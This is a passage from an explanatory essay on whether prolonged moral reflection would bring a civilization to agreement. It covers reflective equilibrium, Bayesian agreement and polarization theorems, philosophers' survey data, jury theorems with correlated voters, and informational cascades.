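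The method is also more conservative when people give more weight to their initial views, as the trolley example showed. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes these weights, they vary with the topic, or each person may choose her own. If people choose their own, two of them could start with all the same judgments and arguments and still end up disagreeing because one is more reluctant to change her mind.

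The objection is most serious for the proposed stopping rule. Graduates of the government's schools could meet both of the rule's conditions, because the views they learned might be coherent. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches. A shared equilibrium therefore can't be enough to end deliberation, and people also need some reason to trust the judgments they started from.

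### Does the order of cases matter?

A person's equilibrium may also depend on which cases she considers first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, the views of people who saw the cases in different orders grew further apart. Rawls accepted that a person might have more than one possible equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reaches.

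The usual reply is that people who know about order effects can correct for them. A civilization could do this by randomly dividing people into groups, giving each group the same cases in a different order, and comparing their conclusions. If the groups agreed, the order would be unlikely to explain their conclusion, while disagreement would give people a specific reason to keep deliberating.

Scanlon suggests something similar for disagreements between individuals. They should find where their reasoning diverged and ask whether one of them made a better decision there. Maya and Tom diverged over whether research on large numbers explains away their first reaction to the galaxy. If Maya learned that people react the same way when the numbers are small, she should probably take that reaction more seriously. If they examine both decisions and find no fault in either, Scanlon would say that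 both views are equally justified. A subjectivist could then let both of them stop, but a realist would have to add that at least one of them is wrong.

Comparing conclusions can also unsettle an equilibrium. Tom may have no reason to revise his views until he learns that his sister, who started where he did, has reached the opposite conclusion. Freivogel similarly argues that members of a group who arrive at drastically different views should suspect that some of them are not really in equilibrium. The first condition of the stopping rule should therefore apply after people have compared their conclusions and know who disagrees with them and why.

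### Using public judgments without waiting for agreement

Governments often need a policy before everyone has reached an equilibrium, let alone the same one. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a method for such cases and applies it to driverless cars. The Moral Machine study had asked millions of people what a driverless car should do in an emergency. Savulescu and colleagues argue that policymakers should neither ignore the public's answers nor let them determine policy directly. Their method weighs public preferences together with ethical principles and theories.

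Savulescu now leads a research programme on the method at the National University of Singapore. The programme's description, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium and Algorithmic Bioethics in Medical Ethics*, lists allocating scarce life-saving resources and mandatory vaccination among the issues on which disagreement can paralyse policy. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare the method with referendums, which often yield only a coarse result and don't capture the reasoning behind people's preferences.

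The public's judgments may also help correct those of experts. Philosophers' verdicts on cases often reflect the principles they already hold, so the verdicts are a poor test of those principles. Members of the public are less likely to have a theory to protect.

Collective reflective equilibrium can produce a single policy because the people who apply the method weigh everyone's judgments together. Members of the public provide some of the input, but they may still be in different equilibria, or in none. The method is therefore a way of acting under disagreement, and a collective equilibrium would not meet the condition that everyone reach the same equilibrium individually. Any remaining disagreement matters little for rules about driverless cars, which a government can change, but much more for an irreversible decision about the galaxies.

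## Should more reflection be expected to bring people together or drive them apart?

Most of the simulated people in the last section reflected alone. Members of a real civilization would share evidence and talk to one another. Several theorems imply that this should lead them to agree, but the theorems' assumptions suit questions of fact better than questions of value.

### Why sharing information can produce agreement

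The best known of these theorems comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two people with the same prior, meaning the same credences before either learns anything privately. Aumann showed that if their current credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

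In Robert Aumann's example, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The one who got heads now thinks the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3, and the other thinks it is 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, because a credence of 2/3 could come from one toss or from several. But if they keep announcing their revised credences, they will eventually announce the same one.

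The proof starts from what the two people commonly know, which narrows the world down to a set of possibilities. Everywhere in that set, the first person's credence in the claim is the same number, say 0.7, whatever she has privately learned. The prior probability of the claim within the whole set must therefore also be 0.7. The same reasoning applies to the second person's credence. Since they share a prior, the claim has only one prior probability within the set, so their credences must match. Merely knowing each other's credences does not guarantee agreement, and Aumann describes a case in which two people know each other's credences but stay at 1/2 and 1/3.

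David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that allows people to start with different priors, as long as they see the same endless stream of evidence. It also requires that neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible. Each can then be certain that their predictions about everything still to come will merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the process with a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11 per cent of the time and an optimist who expects 89 per cent. The true figure is 65 per cent. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. (A related theorem covers this case, because the one by Blackwell and Dubins does not apply to a coin whose bias is fixed in advance.)

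In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simpler model, in which people repeatedly average their opinions. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through an example with three people. We can call them Asha, Ben and Carla, and have their opinions run from 0 (never settle the galaxy) to 1 (settle it as soon as possible). In each round, Asha averages all three opinions, and Ben averages his own with Asha's. Carla gives three quarters of the weight to her own opinion and a quarter to Ben's.

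| | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| In the long run | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The final figure, 3/11, is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which Asha's counts for 3/11 and Ben's and Carla's for 4/11 each. These weights depend only on who listens to whom. If Ben had started at 1 instead of Asha, the group would have settled on 4/11, with no change in anyone's reasons. A group like this always reaches a consensus if every member can influence every other, at least indirectly, and someone gives some weight to her own opinion.

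### When people start from different priors

Aumann had doubts about the assumption of a shared prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people's credences should differ only because their information does. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. This may be evidence against Harsanyi's view, but such people may also suspect each other of bias. Aumann added that reconciling credences makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if people have "innate" differences in their priors. Some moral disagreements may be of this kind. If Maya cares more about total welfare than Tom does, the difference may not come from information that either could share.

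When people differ in this way, a new fact can even drive them apart. Suppose Maya is 90 per cent confident that the better future is the one with more total welfare, and 10 per cent confident that it is the one with higher average welfare. Tom's confidence is split the other way. A plan for settling the galaxy would either raise the total and lower the average, or do the reverse, and both think the two outcomes equally likely. Each is therefore 50 per cent confident that the plan is good. Then researchers establish that it would raise the total. Maya's confidence in the plan rises to 90 per cent and Tom's falls to 10.

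In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart use an example with the same structure to show that two perfectly rational people can move apart when they learn the same thing. They also deny that the theorem about merging opinions supports the hope that enough evidence will bring everyone together, because rationality does not require people to agree in advance about what is possible. Someone who gives a view a credence of exactly zero can never raise it by learning more. Under a weaker assumption, each person must be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarize.

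Their statement of the theorem also assumes that the evidence will eventually settle every question at issue. Observation might settle how many minds a galaxy contains, but it is hard to see what observations would settle whether a billion rich lives are better than a far larger number of simple ones. Maya and Tom could come to make the same predictions about every future observation and still disagree about which future to create.

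### When people disagree about what the evidence means

Even on a factual question, people may be unsure how to read the evidence. Suppose Asha and Ben want to know whether certain simple minds are conscious, and both start by putting the probability at 50 per cent. They can repeat a test as often as they like. Asha is nearly certain that 80 per cent of the results will be positive if the minds are conscious and 20 per cent if they are not. Ben is nearly certain that the figures are 78 and 22. After a million tests, 80 per cent of the results are positive.

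Asha concludes that the minds are conscious. Ben expected neither figure, so his conclusion depends on which explanation of the surprising result he finds more likely. Perhaps he thinks an unconscious imitation would score slightly too high. If he gave this result a chance of 1 in 1,000 for unconscious minds and 1 in 10,000 for conscious ones, his credence that the minds are conscious falls to about 9 per cent. Further tests won't help, because he and Asha already agree on how they will turn out.

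In the standard model of learning, people know how often each signal would occur if a hypothesis were true. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that some extremely small amount of uncertainty about these frequencies is always enough to produce lasting disagreement. Two people can each be almost sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. Whether this happens depends on the kind of uncertainty. In their main example, agreement survives if people consider large surprises extremely improbable, as they would under a normal distribution, but not if they give such surprises somewhat more weight.

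Another of their results matters more for a stopping rule. When the uncertainty is small enough, two people's beliefs can grow very close, stay close for a long time, and then move apart. Both read the coarse early evidence in much the same way, but later they rely on finer details, which they read differently. A civilization that stopped deliberating as soon as its members agreed might be stopping while their agreement was only temporary.

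### People who don't listen

DeGroot's model fails when people stop listening to one another. If Carla gives all the weight to her own opinion, she stays at 0 and eventually pulls Asha and Ben down to 0. The group reaches a consensus, but only because one member refused to change her opinion. If Asha also refuses to change hers, she stays at 1, Ben joins her there, and the group stays divided permanently.

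People may also ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own. Wolitzky describes a version of the model, due to Ulrich Krause, in which each person averages only the opinions within a fixed distance of hers. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and ignore anyone more than 0.3 away. After one round, two are at 0.05 and two at 0.95, and they stay there however long they talk. A civilization could reduce the risk of such a permanent split by keeping people with moderate views in touch with both sides, since each side would still listen to them.

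### Walking away from a common start

Forethought argues that people are unlikely to reach what it calls widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, even under reasonably good conditions. Most people with power would need to have correct moral beliefs and also want to do whatever turns out to be best, even if that meant giving up their present causes.

People already agree about a good deal, but Forethought thinks this is weak evidence of where reflection would take them. Much of the agreement is like that between hedonists and preference theorists, who both value health but for different reasons, and some of it results from pressure to conform. The Mormon church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

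People have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Technology could widen the gap, since some people might stay human while others changed their minds and bodies in many different ways.

How far apart two walkers end up depends on how random their steps are. If both take steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is about 14 step lengths after 100 steps each and about 141 after 10,000. If both also move 1 per cent of the way towards the same point before each step, the typical distance levels off at about ten step lengths. With a pull of 10 per cent, it levels off at about three.

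Even a weak common influence can keep people from drifting apart without limit, although it doesn't bring them to exactly the same views. Forethought claims only that reflection is at least partly random, which is compatible with such an influence. Moral truths might provide one, if they exist and people can discover them by reasoning. Shared human psychology or a shared taste for simple principles could also do so, and would bring people closer together whether or not the views they approached were correct.

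Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have moved in a similar direction in many countries, which might suggest that reflection brings people together. But Forethought argues that people today naturally regard a trend towards their own values as progress. The trend may also have causes that won't last. For instance, liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because trade rewarded countries for resembling one another.

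### Truths that don't motivate and questions left open

Even if moral realism is correct and people come to share true moral beliefs, they may not act on them, like people who think they ought to give to charity but don't. Externalism, a theory of moral judgment, allows for this. Its rival, internalism, holds that anyone who believes an act is wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. But Forethought points out that people who expected an unwelcome moral truth to change their motives could choose not to learn it.

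An argument on the other side is that people's selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy than their altruistic ones, so someone who became a million times richer might spend most of the extra money on doing good. Forethought accepts that altruistic spending would probably rise, but doubts that it would dominate, because some selfish wants have no obvious limit, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival. Forethought also estimates that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn in a year, which does not suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

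If subjectivism is correct, the gap between morality and motivation is much smaller, but people have less reason to reach the same moral views. Suppose two people reflect for centuries and both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. Forethought calls such open choices "free parameters". The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as the weights in the formal model of reflective equilibrium.

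Forethought thinks these disagreements between the two utilitarians matter because it holds that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value possible. On that assumption, a small difference about which experiences are best could make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to the other. People who reject the assumption can accept everything Forethought says about free parameters and still expect enough agreement to act on. Even people who accept it might do well by trading with one another, as long as they can divide resources between their aims.

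### Would better inquiry remove the disagreement?

The strongest reason to expect convergence is that many moral disagreements rest on mistakes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. Other disagreements arise because one person has made a reasoning error she would recognize if someone pointed it out. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove many such mistakes. It could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods, and compare the results.

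Forethought replies that people who make no mistakes can still reach different conclusions, because they start from different values or reflect in different ways. The example of Maya and Tom supports this. They agreed about the plan only while neither knew its effects, and an accurate answer revealed their moral disagreement. Better information should reduce disagreement about euthanasia if the dispute is about consequences, and increase it if not knowing the consequences has kept people from disagreeing.

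People may also limit the advice they are willing to hear. Forethought observes that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone with an AI adviser could likewise tell it to assume her religion is true. Even if she asked for open-ended advice, she might reject it. If her adviser told her that after a million years of thought she would no longer see a reason to favor her partner over a stranger, she would probably still favor her partner.

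This reply is more convincing about what people would do today than about what a whole civilization would do after centuries of reflection. An argument that sounds absurd in one conversation may become familiar over several generations. But the people who accept it by then will have grown up with it, so it will be harder to tell whether they found it convincing or accept it only because they were taught to.

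### What philosophers' disagreements show

Professional philosophers have spent more time on moral arguments than almost anyone, so their opinions are some evidence about what reflection does. In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and received 3,226 responses, 1,803 of them from people with a philosophy post or doctorate. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, they sent the 2009 survey to faculty at leading English-speaking departments and ten others with comparable strength in analytic philosophy. They invited 7,685 philosophers to take a larger survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer in 2020.

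| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible, in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 81.7, no 13.1 |
| Should one divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five? | Yes 63.4, no 13.3 |
| Are there moral truths? | Realism 62.1, antirealism 26.1 |
| Should one push a man off a bridge to save five? | No 56.0, yes 22.0 |
| May people eat animals and animal products? | Both 48.0, animal products only 26.5, neither 18.4 |
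| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37.0, deontology 32.1, consequentialism 30.6 |

Philosophers agree much more about abortion than about any moral theory, which suggests that people can converge on a practical verdict without settling the principles behind it. But philosophers still disagree about other practical questions, even though they have easy access to the same arguments. A fifth of them would push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and they are split about whether it is wrong to eat meat.

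The difference between the overall figures for 2009 and 2020 is not a reliable measure of change. The later survey covered many more departments, made it easier to choose several answers, and excluded people who skipped a question or didn't know enough to answer. Even within the same departments, retirements and new appointments over eleven years could shift the figures without anyone changing their mind.

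In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2015) measures progress mainly by whether philosophers converge on the truth about the big questions, which is a stricter test than whether they agree. He finds that philosophers have historically made less progress than the hard sciences.

The surveys are a poor forecast of a long reflection. Philosophers fit their arguments around teaching and administration, build careers by disagreeing with one another, and tend to stop debating a question once someone settles it. Most respondents were also trained in one tradition, so a more varied group might be even more divided. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human brains are badly suited to philosophy. If he is right, much better thinkers might resolve centuries-old disputes, but they would also find new distinctions and could disagree about those.

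The surveys weaken the hope that people will agree once they have all heard the main arguments. To learn whether better thinking would change this, a civilization could give groups with opposed moral views the same improved tools and evidence, then measure whether their views converge. It would have to keep measuring for a long time, because people's views can converge for years before they begin to interpret the evidence differently.

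## Is agreement evidence that a moral conclusion is right?

The evidential argument for stopping works only if deliberators are much more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. Jury theorems, developed mainly with courts and elections in mind, describe conditions under which this is true. Those conditions are harder to meet and to check for moral questions.

### Condorcet's theorem

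The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where one answer is correct regardless of how the group votes. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Independence.** Whether one person is right gives no information about whether anyone else is.
- **Competence.** Each person has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.

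It follows that a majority vote is more likely to be right in a larger group (comparing groups with an odd number of members, to avoid ties), and that the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time in a group of three, about 84 per cent in a group of 101, and about 99.9 per cent in a group of 1,001. The votes are like tosses of a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time. One toss reveals little about the bias, but after a thousand tosses heads will almost certainly have come up more often than tails.

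The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that the vote does not create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that this does not require moral realism. A constructivist can use the theorem as long as the society settled its moral standard before the vote. But anyone who thinks agreement itself makes a conclusion right can't also treat the agreement as evidence for it.

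There are also versions for subjectivists, in which the correct answer differs from person to person and each votes for what she thinks is correct for her. Under similar assumptions, the majority tends to choose the answer that is correct for most people. A civilization could then be confident it had found what most of its members would want on reflection, but that answer would still be wrong for the minority.

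### How much evidence a vote provides

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that a group will get the right answer. A civilization deciding whether to stop deliberating would already know the result of the vote, and would want to know how likely the winning side is to be right.

A vote for a conclusion is p/(1−p) times as likely if the conclusion is right as if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds by that amount. A vote against divides the odds by the same amount. Opposing votes therefore cancel out, and if h people vote for the conclusion and k vote against it,

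posterior odds = prior odds × (p/(1−p))^(h−k).

The strength of the evidence then depends only on the margin, h−k. List (2004) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 instead of 12.

The result is even stranger with larger groups. Suppose each person is right 55 per cent of the time and the prior odds are even. A vote of 67 to 34 raises the odds that the majority is right to about 750 to 1. A vote of 5,200 to 4,800 raises them to about 7 × 10^34 to 1, even though 48 per cent of the voters disagreed.

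Hardly anyone would be that confident after such a close vote, but under the formula's assumptions, such a vote would almost never happen. If 10,000 people voted independently and each was right 55 per cent of the time, the conclusion would nearly always get between 5,350 and 5,650 votes if it was right, and between 4,350 and 4,650 if it was wrong. A total of 5,200 is far outside both ranges. The formula's confidence comes from dividing one tiny probability by an even smaller one.

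Lowering p doesn't help much. If each person is right 52 per cent of the time, one would expect a right answer to get 5,200 votes, but the odds are still about 80 trillion to 1. Most of this confidence comes from assuming that each of the 10,000 votes is independent evidence.

### Why votes are not independent

People can vote in secret, without influencing one another, and still make the same mistakes. They may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. On moral questions they may also share a religion, an education or an evolved emotional reaction.

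Clemen and Winkler worked out how much such correlations reduce the value of consulting more people. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then n people provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 people are worth about nine independent ones, and 10,000 are worth just under ten. No group, however large, is worth more than ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe upper limits of this kind as "remarkably low".

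Suppose again that each person is right 55 per cent of the time, and that the correlation between their judgments is 0.1. An approximation that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies to groups of AI models implies that the majority is then right about 62 per cent of the time, whether the group has 101 members or 10,000.

A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 between thirteen *Time* magazine managers' and salespeople's forecasts of how many pages the magazine would sell. Studies of medical experts found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic models found 0.82 to 0.96. Some of this correlation is harmless, because experts who are all close to the truth will also be close to one another. Separating correlated errors from shared accuracy requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can do this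 for moral judgments.

The source of the correlation matters as well as its size. In one model of dependence, everyone sometimes copies an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) translates this model into correlations so that it can be compared with others. Suppose the leader is right 55 per cent of the time, like everyone else, and each person copies her on slightly more than one question in eleven. In a very large group, that is enough copying to make the majority wrong whenever she is wrong, so the group is right only 55 per cent of the time. Yet the correlation between any two followers is less than 0.01, and the formula for effective numbers would count the whole group as about 120 independent people.

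### When shared influences mislead everyone

One way to save the theorem is to require only that people's judgments be independent given the influences they share. Two students of the same teacher tend to make the same mistakes, but once we know what she taught them, we may learn nothing more about one student's mistakes from the other's.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this defense of independence makes the competence assumption harder to defend. People may be right more often than not across all questions, but they are unlikely to be when their evidence or education is misleading. Taking more shared influences into account makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that people are competent under every combination of those influences.

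They solve this by weakening the competence assumption. People may sometimes be worse than chance, as long as they are better than chance by the same margin at least as often. For example, a person's probability of being right must be 60 per cent at least as often as it is 40 per cent.

Suppose that on 70 per cent of moral questions the shared influences are helpful, and each person is right 60 per cent of the time. On the other 30 per cent they are misleading, and each person is right only 40 per cent of the time. Overall, each person is right 54 per cent of the time, while a majority of 101 people is right about 69 per cent of the time. But even an enormous group is right only 70 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly all the questions with misleading influences wrong. In general, as a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that its shared influences favor the truth,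 plus half the probability that they are neutral.

The same idea removes the strange result about margins. The table compares Condorcet's assumptions with a model in which people are still right 55 per cent of the time on average, but their reliability varies enough between questions to give their votes a correlation of 0.1. The variation follows a beta distribution, a standard way to model an uncertain proportion. The prior odds are even in both cases.

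| Vote | Odds if votes are independent | Odds if reliability varies |
|---|---|---|
| 67 to 34 | 750 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5,200 to 4,800 | 7 × 10^34 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 8,000 to 2,000 | 10^523 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

The two-thirds majority is now better evidence than the narrow one, as most people would expect. But none of these votes would justify an irreversible decision unless the case for the conclusion was already strong.

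Discussion makes people's judgments more alike and so less independent, but it also lets people pool evidence and correct mistakes, which usually makes each person more reliable. A civilization could keep some independence and still gain some reliability by dividing people into groups that have no contact with each other, as it might do to check for order effects. If eleven groups were each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Real groups would do worse, because they would still share a history and human psychology.

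### Can anyone check moral competence?

Doctors can find out whether a medical test is reliable by comparing its results with what they later learn about the patients. Moral judgments have no similar check. People today could assess what earlier generations believed about slavery, but they would be relying on their own moral views to do it.

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest using the vote itself to estimate how reliable the voters are. If a large group of independent voters splits 60 to 40, each voter's probability of being right must have been about 0.6 if the majority was right, or about 0.4 if it was wrong. One then has to decide which figure is more believable. Someone who generally trusts other people's judgment may easily choose 0.7 over 0.3 after a 70 to 30 vote, but have little basis for choosing 0.501 over 0.499 after a vote of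 50.1 to 49.9.

A vote can't show by itself whether the voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose someone thinks both answers to a moral question are equally likely. She is 80 per cent confident that voters are right 55 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent confident that they are right only 45 per cent of the time. However many of them vote the same way, she should never be more than 80 per cent confident in the majority's answer.

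Inconsistency provides some evidence about people's competence even when nobody knows the right answers. If someone answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions in two equivalent wordings and contradicts herself on 30 of them, at least 30 of her 200 answers are wrong, so she is right at most 85 per cent of the time. But consistency can't show that people are reliable, because a person who never contradicts herself might still be wrong about everything.

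Goodin and Estlund argue that voters can do worse than chance if they all rely on the same misleading source, even though someone who knows nothing could match chance by tossing a coin. They also describe a racially charged vote in an electorate that is 90 per cent white, where 90 per cent of voters choose the same option. The result may show only that people voted along racial lines. On some moral questions, all the voters may share an interest in one answer, as meat eaters do when they vote on the treatment of animals, or living people when they vote on how much to leave to later generations. If that interest reduces each person's chance of being right to 45 per cent, a majority of 101 people is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and larger groups do worse.

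### Estlund's doubts and the optimists' replies

Philosophers who think democracy tends to produce good decisions disagree about whether jury theorems help to show it. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) argues that fairness alone can't explain democracy's value, because a coin toss would be just as fair. People want their views to count partly because they expect those views to produce better decisions than a coin toss would. But he doubts that voters are as competent as Condorcet's theorem requires, and thinks the theorem is too shaky a foundation for democratic authority.

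The political theorist Hélène Landemore is more optimistic. According to the review *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), her book *Democratic Reason* relies on Condorcet's theorem and on the assumption that people act in good faith and judge better than chance on average. She also uses the diversity prediction theorem, which does not require people's judgments to be independent. It shows that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. If the true value is 50 and two people guess 40 and 70, their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The variance of their guesses is 225, and their average guess of 55 has a squared error of 25. The average guess therefore does at least as well as a typical member's, but it may still be far from the truth if everyone errs in the same direction.

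Goodin defends jury theorems partly by showing that they don't require people to be right most of the time. He and Christian List proved that if independent voters choose among several options, and each voter is more likely to choose the right one than any other single option, the right one will almost certainly get the most votes in a large enough group. Suppose there are four moral theories, and each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the true one and a 20 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. With enough voters, the true theory will almost certainly come first.

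The result changes if the civilization asks about each theory separately. If people approve only the theory they would have chosen, about 60 per cent will vote against the true one and about 80 per cent against each of the others, so the majority will reject all four. This is a version of what Estlund calls the disjunction problem. People may often fail to recognize a very specific truth, because they have to weigh it against every other possibility at once. A civilization that wants informative votes should therefore ask people to choose between comparably specific answers.

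The optimists' case is strongest for moral questions in general. Most people can tell that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and easy questions like this raise their average accuracy. But the questions left after a long reflection would be the ones people had struggled to agree on, so a good record on easy questions would be weak evidence of competence on the hard ones.

Giving more weight to the votes of better judges might help. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that the theorem's conclusion almost never holds for an arbitrary sequence of voters, but almost always holds if the votes are given suitable weights that reflect how rational each voter is. But someone would have to assign the weights, and people who disagree about morality will probably also disagree about who judges it well. Estlund adds that expertise does not by itself confer authority.

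### What a higher threshold adds

Many people would want more than a bare majority before a civilization does something irreversible. On Condorcet's assumptions, requiring a higher percentage is a poor way to get stronger evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on the majority's lead in votes, whatever the size of the group. If the prior odds are even and each person is right 55 per cent of the time, a lead of 23 votes makes the majority's answer at least 99 per cent likely to be right, and a lead of 35 makes it 99.9 per cent likely.

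Requiring a fixed percentage of votes can even make a group unlikely to accept a right conclusion. Suppose a civilization accepts a conclusion only if two thirds of voters support it. If each person is right 55 per cent of the time, a group of 101 will approve a right conclusion less than 1 per cent of the time, and a larger group almost never will. List accepts that there may be other reasons to require a fixed percentage, such as protecting minorities or making a decision more legitimate.

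If people find it easier to accept a conclusion than to reject it, majority support can be evidence against it. Suppose people support a good plan for the galaxy 90 per cent of the time but reject a bad one only 60 per cent of the time, because the plan is flattering or exciting. Each vote in favor then multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 2.25, while each vote against divides them by 6. If the votes are independent, a 60 to 40 majority for the plan is strong evidence against it. The result is evidence for the plan only when support passes about 69 per cent.

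A higher percentage also provides better evidence in the model where reliability varies between questions. But support can be suspiciously high. In Goodin and Estlund's example, only two US senators opposed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorized American military action in Vietnam. They find it hard to believe that politicians could be so reliable on any question, and think the senators all relied on President Johnson's false account of events.

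Unanimous agreement can be evidence against a moral conclusion. Suppose twenty people vote on one. If it is right, each independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it. If it is wrong, there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared influence makes all of them support it, and otherwise each independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. A vote of 16 to 4 in favour is then overwhelming evidence that the conclusion is right. But a unanimous vote in favour has a probability of about 1 per cent if the conclusion is right and 5 per cent if it is wrong, so someone who began with even odds should now be about 19 per cent confident in it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds the same possibility in a more general model, when errors are more strongly correlated in bad cases than in good ones.

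### Voting under a unanimity rule

A rule that requires unanimity can also change how people vote. Suppose twelve jurors each have private evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, and one juror's evidence points to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If they all vote on their own evidence, eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, which makes guilt about a million times as likely as innocence if the prior odds were even. So she votes to convict despite her own evidence. But if the other jurors reason as she does, their votes contain much less information than she supposed.

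Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) shows that when jurors take this into account, a unanimity rule can make both kinds of mistake common, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) later tested groups of three and six and found that many people did vote to convict against their own evidence under a unanimity rule, although the groups' decisions did not entirely fit the theory.

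Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), adds two features of real juries to the model: jurors can talk before they vote, and a failure to agree can lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. For each feature, he finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity does better than any other voting rule. A long reflection would have both features, since people could discuss their reasons and a failure to agree would normally lead to more deliberation.

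People who think everyone else has already decided may go along with them, and their votes would then add little evidence that the conclusion is right. A civilization could reduce this problem by asking people their opinions privately before they learn how others intend to vote. If 70 per cent privately support a conclusion and 99 per cent later vote for it, the civilization should ask why support rose. New arguments might justify the change, but if people gave way only because they were outnumbered, the private figure is better evidence.

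## How can a group come to agree for the wrong reasons?

A spurious consensus is agreement caused by something other than the merits of the view. The government that redesigned its schools created one deliberately. Groups can also create one by accident, when people copy one another's conclusions or when dissenters leave or become too tired to object.

### Copying earlier decisions

People who are unsure often treat other people's choices as evidence, which is usually sensible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead a group of rational people into the same mistake. In the paper's model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a plan for settling the galaxy. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before her decided, but not what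 evidence they had.

Suppose each person's evidence is right two times in three, the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own. The first two people each do what their own evidence suggests. If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. But if both choose the plan, the third person chooses it too, even if her own evidence is against it, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Others therefore can't infer her evidence from her choice, so the fourth person and everyone after her reason the same way. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

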